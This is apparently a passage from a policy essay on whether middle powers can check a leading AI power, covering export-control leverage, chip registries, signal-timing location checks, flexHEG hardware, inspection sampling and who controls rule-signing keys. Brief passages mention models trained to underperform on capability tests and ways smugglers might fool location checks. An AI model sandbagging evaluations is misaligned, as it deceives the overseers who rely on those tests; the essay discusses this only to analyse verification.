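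The Dutch government has been far more cautious. When members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment for China, the government sent a trade delegation to lobby against it. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains that ASML depends on the American market and American technology, which also makes it subject to American law. For example, ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the two countries' export-control negotiations and found that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage on its own.

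Restricting ASML's exports would also be a slow way to restrain American AI. American companies get most of their AI chips from factories in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to stop selling to those factories. The factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have, and ASML would lose a lot of money in the meantime. Even a ban on selling its older type of machine to China could cost it a quarter of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban*.

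A threat like this makes sense only if it is likely enough to work. Let b be the value of the concession that the country wants, q the chance that the leader grants it, and c the cost of carrying out the threat if the leader refuses, including retaliation. The threat is worth making when

q × b > (1 − q) × c

If a supplier country would gain 30 if the leader gave in and lose 20 if it retaliated, pressuring the leader is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 40 percent likely to give in. A small country acting alone may have a much lower chance of success. Several suppliers acting together could raise that chance, and each might face milder retaliation, but they would first have to trust one another not to make a separate deal.

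The Netherlands could instead threaten to sell more to China. Bond University argues that even hinting at this would immediately shift leverage away from Washington, and ASML would gain revenue instead of losing it. But the extra sales would narrow the American lead only by helping China, not by holding back American companies. Washington could also respond by withholding the American parts.

Taiwan could act much faster because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through its packaging plants. If American computing power would otherwise double in a year, a one-year halt in supply would leave the United States with half the computing power it expected. Other countries that buy Taiwan's chips would also get none, so the American lead over them would hardly change. Taiwan also relies on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese attack, so it has more to lose from a dispute with the United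 States than almost any other country.

Taiwan's export restrictions have targeted Chinese companies and South Africa. In June 2025, Taiwan began requiring permits for sales to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. That September, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, but suspended them within days.

China has had some success using its control of mineral supplies as a chokepoint against the United States, the leader in AI. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, notes that soon after Beijing cut mineral supplies, Trump lowered tariffs and again allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia also wanted those sales, so minerals may not have been the only reason. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* treats the "framework deal" of June 2025 as the point when the United States began to discover what such coercion feels like. China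 is a large economy that doesn't rely on American protection, so it could bear retaliation that would ruin a smaller state. Even so, it won only relief from limits on itself and no limit on American AI.

Middle powers might also prefer getting better access to the leader's AI over weakening the leader. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal in which allies keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and it keeps giving them access to its best AI. The allies might worry that the United States would break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Forethought suggests that they could demand kill switches on American data centres that would let them destroy the centres if they lost access. This would be a check on the leader, but the allies would have to obtain it while the United States still needed their chips.

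### Do these measures add up to a check?

Other states could make coercion less effective by keeping an open-weight model that they can run on their own machines. Suppose a country gains 100 units of benefit a year from a foreign closed model and would gain 80 from an open-weight one. If the foreign power withdrew the closed model, the country would lose 20 units a year instead of 100. It could then refuse a demand that would leave it 50 units worse off, even though the foreign power's AI was as capable as before.

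The leading AI power also has foreign business to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and depend heavily on investors' confidence. European fines, Indian data rules and lost government contracts might each be minor, but together they could make offending foreign customers expensive. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with its AI companies, other countries may mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly.

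However, the companies' commercial interests didn't prevent the order of June 2026. No middle power has yet used these measures to reduce what American companies can build. Most fallbacks also run on American chips, so a country that can keep using its existing machines may still need the US government's permission to buy more.

A country can become more exposed even as its fallback improves, if the foreign model's value grows by more. If the foreign model comes to be worth 300 units a year to the country and the fallback 120, the leader can threaten to take away the difference of 180, which is more than the country had at risk before it had any fallback.

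## How could a limit be checked, and who would control the enforcement?

A country that secures a limit on a foreign AI power gains little unless it can tell whether the other side is complying. The difficulty of checking depends on what the limit covers. The table lists the possibilities from easiest to hardest to check.

| What a limit counts | Main way to check it | Does the method exist? | Main weakness |
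|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Factory records, a registry, inspections | Mostly, but not as an international system | Front companies, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Where chips are | Timing a chip's replies to a nearby server | Yes, with little use so far | Chips that stop replying |
| What chips compute | Tamper-resistant processors that record the work | Parts exist, but the whole is a design | Tampering and software flaws |
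| How capable a model is | Tests on trusted hardware | Prototypes of private testing | Models trained to do badly on tests |

Inspectors can count chips, but a computation leaves no trace once it ends unless something recorded it, and inspectors have to infer a model's abilities from its answers. Unfortunately, states care most about those abilities. They worry about a rival's chips mainly because of what models running on them might do.

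### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors can count advanced AI chips most easily where they are made, because few factories can make them. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would check a random selection of each. At a data centre, they would confirm that the registered owner still had the chips, and at a factory, that no production line was making unregistered ones.

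Checking a limit would require a census of the chips already in use, based on chipmakers' sales records. The census could cover most of these chips because a few large companies own the majority. But it couldn't prove that a government had no secret data centre, since the government might make companies falsify their records. States would also rely on their intelligence agencies, which could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images or for AI researchers who suddenly changed their routines.

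A registry also has to record the real buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Even a perfect count at the factory would have recorded the wrong owner for those chips. Chips are also often hard to trace after the first sale. A researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says BIS, the US export control agency, has no reliable way to know where exported chips end up. Restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, partly through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade.

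Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because anyone who bought enough of them to matter would attract attention. That may be optimistic, since Chinese companies have openly ordered millions of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards.

Informants can reveal violations that don't appear in records. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee whose report led to a $100 million fine could receive up to $30 million, which might be more than a smuggler would pay the employee to stay silent.

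### Timing a chip's reply

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways of locating a chip and considers signal delay the most promising. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

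d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. China is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so if a server there gets a reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip isn't in China.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. To fake the right location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the landmark. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that a smuggler would have to fool them for thousands of chips to hide a large data centre.

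The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Petrie and colleagues usually expect only enough precision to identify the country, though they think a landmark very close to the chip could do much better. Either estimate is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show which side of the Vietnam-China border a warehouse is on if it sits right beside it.

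A missing reply is harder to interpret than a late one, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in another country. If a country had a million chips and 1 percent failed each year, its government could claim that 10,000 missing chips had broken. That is enough for a cluster of the kind that trained the GPT-4 generation of models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that inspectors can count them.

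IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who uses it and what it is used for. A location check verifies only where the chip is, so it would not detect remote rentals.

### Location checks in American law and business

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably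 become law.

The Chip Security Act might not require any chip to report its location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and companies' written statements as alternatives to signals from the chip. In the March version of the bill, the Commerce Department would choose among these methods and have a year to impose a requirement. The department could also waive parts of the law that might hurt American competitiveness. Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the inspections in that version are "periodic" and need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

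Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that CSET found signals from the chip to be the cheapest of the options, and that MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade.

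Nvidia has since taken a partial step in this direction. On 30 November, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that a program on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and that customers can use the results to show BIS where their chips are. The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove their identity cryptographically through the software.

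The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 percent of the world's stock if each counts as one H100. Nvidia has given no starting date for the requirement. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties. Nvidia would lose sales if its own checks found much smuggling, and it said in October that diversion was "insignificant".

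### Recording what chips compute

Enforcing a cap on training runs requires evidence of what chips did, and knowing where they are doesn't provide it. Petrie and colleagues propose getting this evidence from flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). In their design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

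The guarantee processors would attach a receipt to each intermediate result in a training run. If three devices contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a result, its receipt would record 9 units. At the end of the run, the processors could certify that training the model had used less computation than an agreed limit, without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained it.

Showing that a forbidden run never happened is harder, because the owner has to account for everything the chips did. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at full rated speed. If receipts and records of idle time accounted for 98 percent of that, the missing 2 percent would be about 10²⁴ operations, enough for the largest training run the draft treaty against superintelligence allows. A larger data centre would have to account for more than 98 percent to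 keep the gap that small.

FlexHEGs are still only a design, but some of their parts exist. Companies already sell AI chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip prove how it is configured. Petrie and colleagues think early versions could combine these chips with modified network cards, locks, seals and cameras. They expect it to take several years to develop a system that could withstand a hostile government, which would own the device and have unlimited time alone with it.

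### Testing the model itself

A limit on capability would need a trustworthy test as well as trustworthy hardware. Engineers have used confidential computing to build a prototype test that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Both learn only the score. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail those particular questions, but the developer might still train it to hide a whole ability, such as hacking.

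Some of the uses states fear can't be identified from the computation alone. A model that searches a hospital's software for vulnerabilities performs much the same computation whether the hospital or a criminal requested the search. Inspectors couldn't distinguish the two using a processor beside the chip, so they would still need to know who the users were.

### How many altered devices could slip through?

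A state might also corrupt flexHEGs at the factory, so that some of them signed false receipts. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examining them thoroughly, including by imaging their circuits. If inspectors test a share p of all devices and n devices are altered, the chance that they test at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula gives the chance of testing at least one altered device, although the footnote describes it as the chance of testing none. With 1,000 altered devices, the chance is 63 percent, and it falls quickly for smaller batches.

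| Altered devices | Inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | Inspectors test 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures also assume that the examination always finds the alteration. If it finds only half of them, the 63 percent becomes 39 percent.

Sampling works best against cheating that requires many devices, such as secretly training a large model. Someone who wants to steal a model's weights may need to alter only one device, which has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding the test.

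Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a state that altered a small batch would receive few of them. Suppose a state receives a tenth of a factory's output and wants 100 altered devices. It would have to alter about 1,000 instead of 100, which raises the chance that inspectors test an altered device from 10 to 63 percent.

### What an inspection gives away

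Inspections that prove compliance can also reveal secrets or help an enemy choose targets. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2020, cited by Aarne and Petrie). An agreement must allow enough inspection to satisfy the other side, but not so much that the inspected state would be safer without the agreement, and for some weapons there may be no level of inspection that meets both conditions.

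Inspecting AI facilities can expose both their weak points and a developer's methods. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees its power lines and cooling system, which would be useful for the sabotage that some strategists want states to threaten. An inspector who reads training records may learn how the developer trains its models. A leader with twice as many chips as its rival and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. If inspections reveal those methods and the rival adopts them, the leader's advantage falls to two to one, even if both sides obey every rule. The leader therefore has more to lose from revealing its training methods, while a weaker state may worry more about revealing where its few data centres are.

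FlexHEGs are meant to ease the trade-off by releasing only a conclusion, such as "no training run exceeded the limit". Even a military data centre with no outside connection could release such a signed statement. A location check can also be made deliberately imprecise, with the device delaying its reply so that the result confirms only that it is in the right country.

The trade-off remains, however. Petrie and colleagues admit that nobody could trust the first sealed enclosures completely, so inspectors would sometimes have to look at them. The inspectors would need a list of the devices' owners and locations, which an attacker could also use to choose targets.

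Rivals would have to trust the design as well. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and China would presumably have similar suspicions about an American guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that engineers from both sides could design the device together and justify each choice. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. In their example, this raises the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

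### Hardware that reports and hardware that blocks

States could use flexHEGs only to verify compliance, or they could also program them to block forbidden work. If the devices only verify, an owner can break a rule or stop providing evidence at any time, and other states have to respond with sanctions or by leaving the agreement too. Blocking prevents even smuggled chips from doing the forbidden work, and it keeps states from suddenly abandoning the rules on the chips they already have.

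Suppose two states have 5 million chips each. If their agreement only verifies how the chips are used and then collapses, both can switch all their chips to forbidden work the same day, so neither gets far ahead at first. If the agreement instead blocks forbidden work, a state that finds a flaw in the blocking might free its 5 million chips while its rival can use only 100,000 older chips without flexHEGs, an advantage of 50 to one.

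How bad the second case gets depends on the flaw. If engineers have to open each device by hand and can manage 100 a day, freeing 5 million would take 137 years, whereas a software flaw could free them all in an afternoon. The cheating state might also be able to block the update that would let its rival respond.

Aarne and Petrie think agreements limited to verification would probably be more stable, because the first state to cheat would gain a smaller lead, and in their model the size of that lead largely determines whether cheating is worthwhile. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of forbidden work could bring permanent dominance, since detection would come too late. They didn't consider this plausible in 2025.

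States could also combine the two approaches. The hardware could block a few clearly defined things, such as training runs above a certain size, and report on things that are harder to define. An owner could also voluntarily accept a rule that they can't remove for a fixed period, such as a year.

### Who holds the keys?

If hardware enforces the rules, whoever can change the rules has power over every chip. In the design Aarne and Petrie describe, a flexHEG accepts new rules only if certain states, called approvers, have signed them with their secret keys. The rules also expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners can't keep running old rules that suit them better. The chips then lock unless the approvers have signed new rules, so approvers can shut chips down by refusing to sign.

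Suppose there are n approvers with one key each, and the chips need k signatures. Any k approvers can then impose rules on the rest, and any n − k + 1 can shut everyone down by refusing to sign. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed | Approvers who can impose rules on the rest | Approvers who can shut everyone down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one | All three together |
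| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | None, since all must agree | Any one |

Under majority voting, the United States and the European Union could, for example, pass a rule that slowed down chips used mainly in China. Requiring unanimity would prevent that, but China could then threaten to let every chip in the world lock unless it got what it wanted. If k of n states must sign, any k can impose a rule and any n − k + 1 can withhold approval. These two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so making one of these abuses harder makes the other easier. Adding approvers doesn't solve this. If 10 of 15 states must sign, 10 can overrule the other five, and six can shut down the chips in all 15.

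Aarne and Petrie propose that all approvers would have to sign new rules, but fewer signatures, or even one, would be enough to extend existing rules. If one is enough, no approver can be overruled on new rules or cause a shutdown alone by refusing an extension.

That creates an opportunity to cheat. All three approvers could sign a ban on a dangerous training method while one of them secretly extends the old rules for its own chips. Those chips would have no way to detect that a newer rule exists. States could require every chip to prove which version of the rules it is running, but a government could say that some chips had been lost in transit. Devices that number every signature might prevent double signing, though nobody has worked out the details. Requiring unanimity also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide whether there is a rule against it.

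One government could also hold all the keys. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to check it before connecting. If an American agency alone issued the licences, n and k would both be 1, and that agency could impose rules and shut chips down by itself. Refusing to renew licences could cut a country off from every model it ran on the affected chips, including open-weight ones, whereas the June 2026 order to Anthropic cut foreigners off from two models. The current bill, by contrast, would reveal where chips are without disabling them, and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that an earlier text said the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch.

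### Would the safeguards prevent abuse?

Some of the proposed safeguards limit what the approvers can control. Aarne and Petrie would put the blocking hardware only on specialised AI chips, never on phones or personal computers. If the rules expired, chips could fall back on permanent basic permissions. Small clusters could then run anything, and large ones could keep running models already approved as safe. A hospital, for example, could keep using its diagnostic model during a dispute between governments. The fallback would remove much of the threat of a shutdown, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into the first devices.

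Other safeguards limit how the approvers can use their control. A licence could remain valid if any one of several major states signed it, so cutting someone off would require all of them to refuse. A regional lock could make chips work only near an authorised landmark, which would let the landmark's operator restrict a region but not single out one company's chips within it. States could also forbid certain kinds of future rules in advance, but nobody knows how to define an unfair rule precisely enough for a chip to detect one.

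Verification alone avoids most of these dangers, because it gives nobody a new way to switch off a chip. Chip owners know what they are proving and can refuse. But someone still has to punish a state that refuses or cheats, and only strong states can punish the United States or China. Either of them could impose sanctions on a small country that refused.

The safeguards therefore do more to stop one approver from dominating the others than to protect countries that aren't approvers. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or blocs, and suggest that smaller states could share a key. A shared key would give them a veto if approval had to be unanimous, but they would have to agree on when to use it. Under majority rule, the major states could outvote them.

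A state that could make its own advanced chips could also leave the agreement more easily, by gradually replacing its flexHEG chips with ordinary ones. No country has the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips today, but the United States and China are much closer to it than Brazil or Kenya. Brazil and Kenya would have to follow whatever rules the approvers signed or use only the small clusters that the basic permissions allowed.
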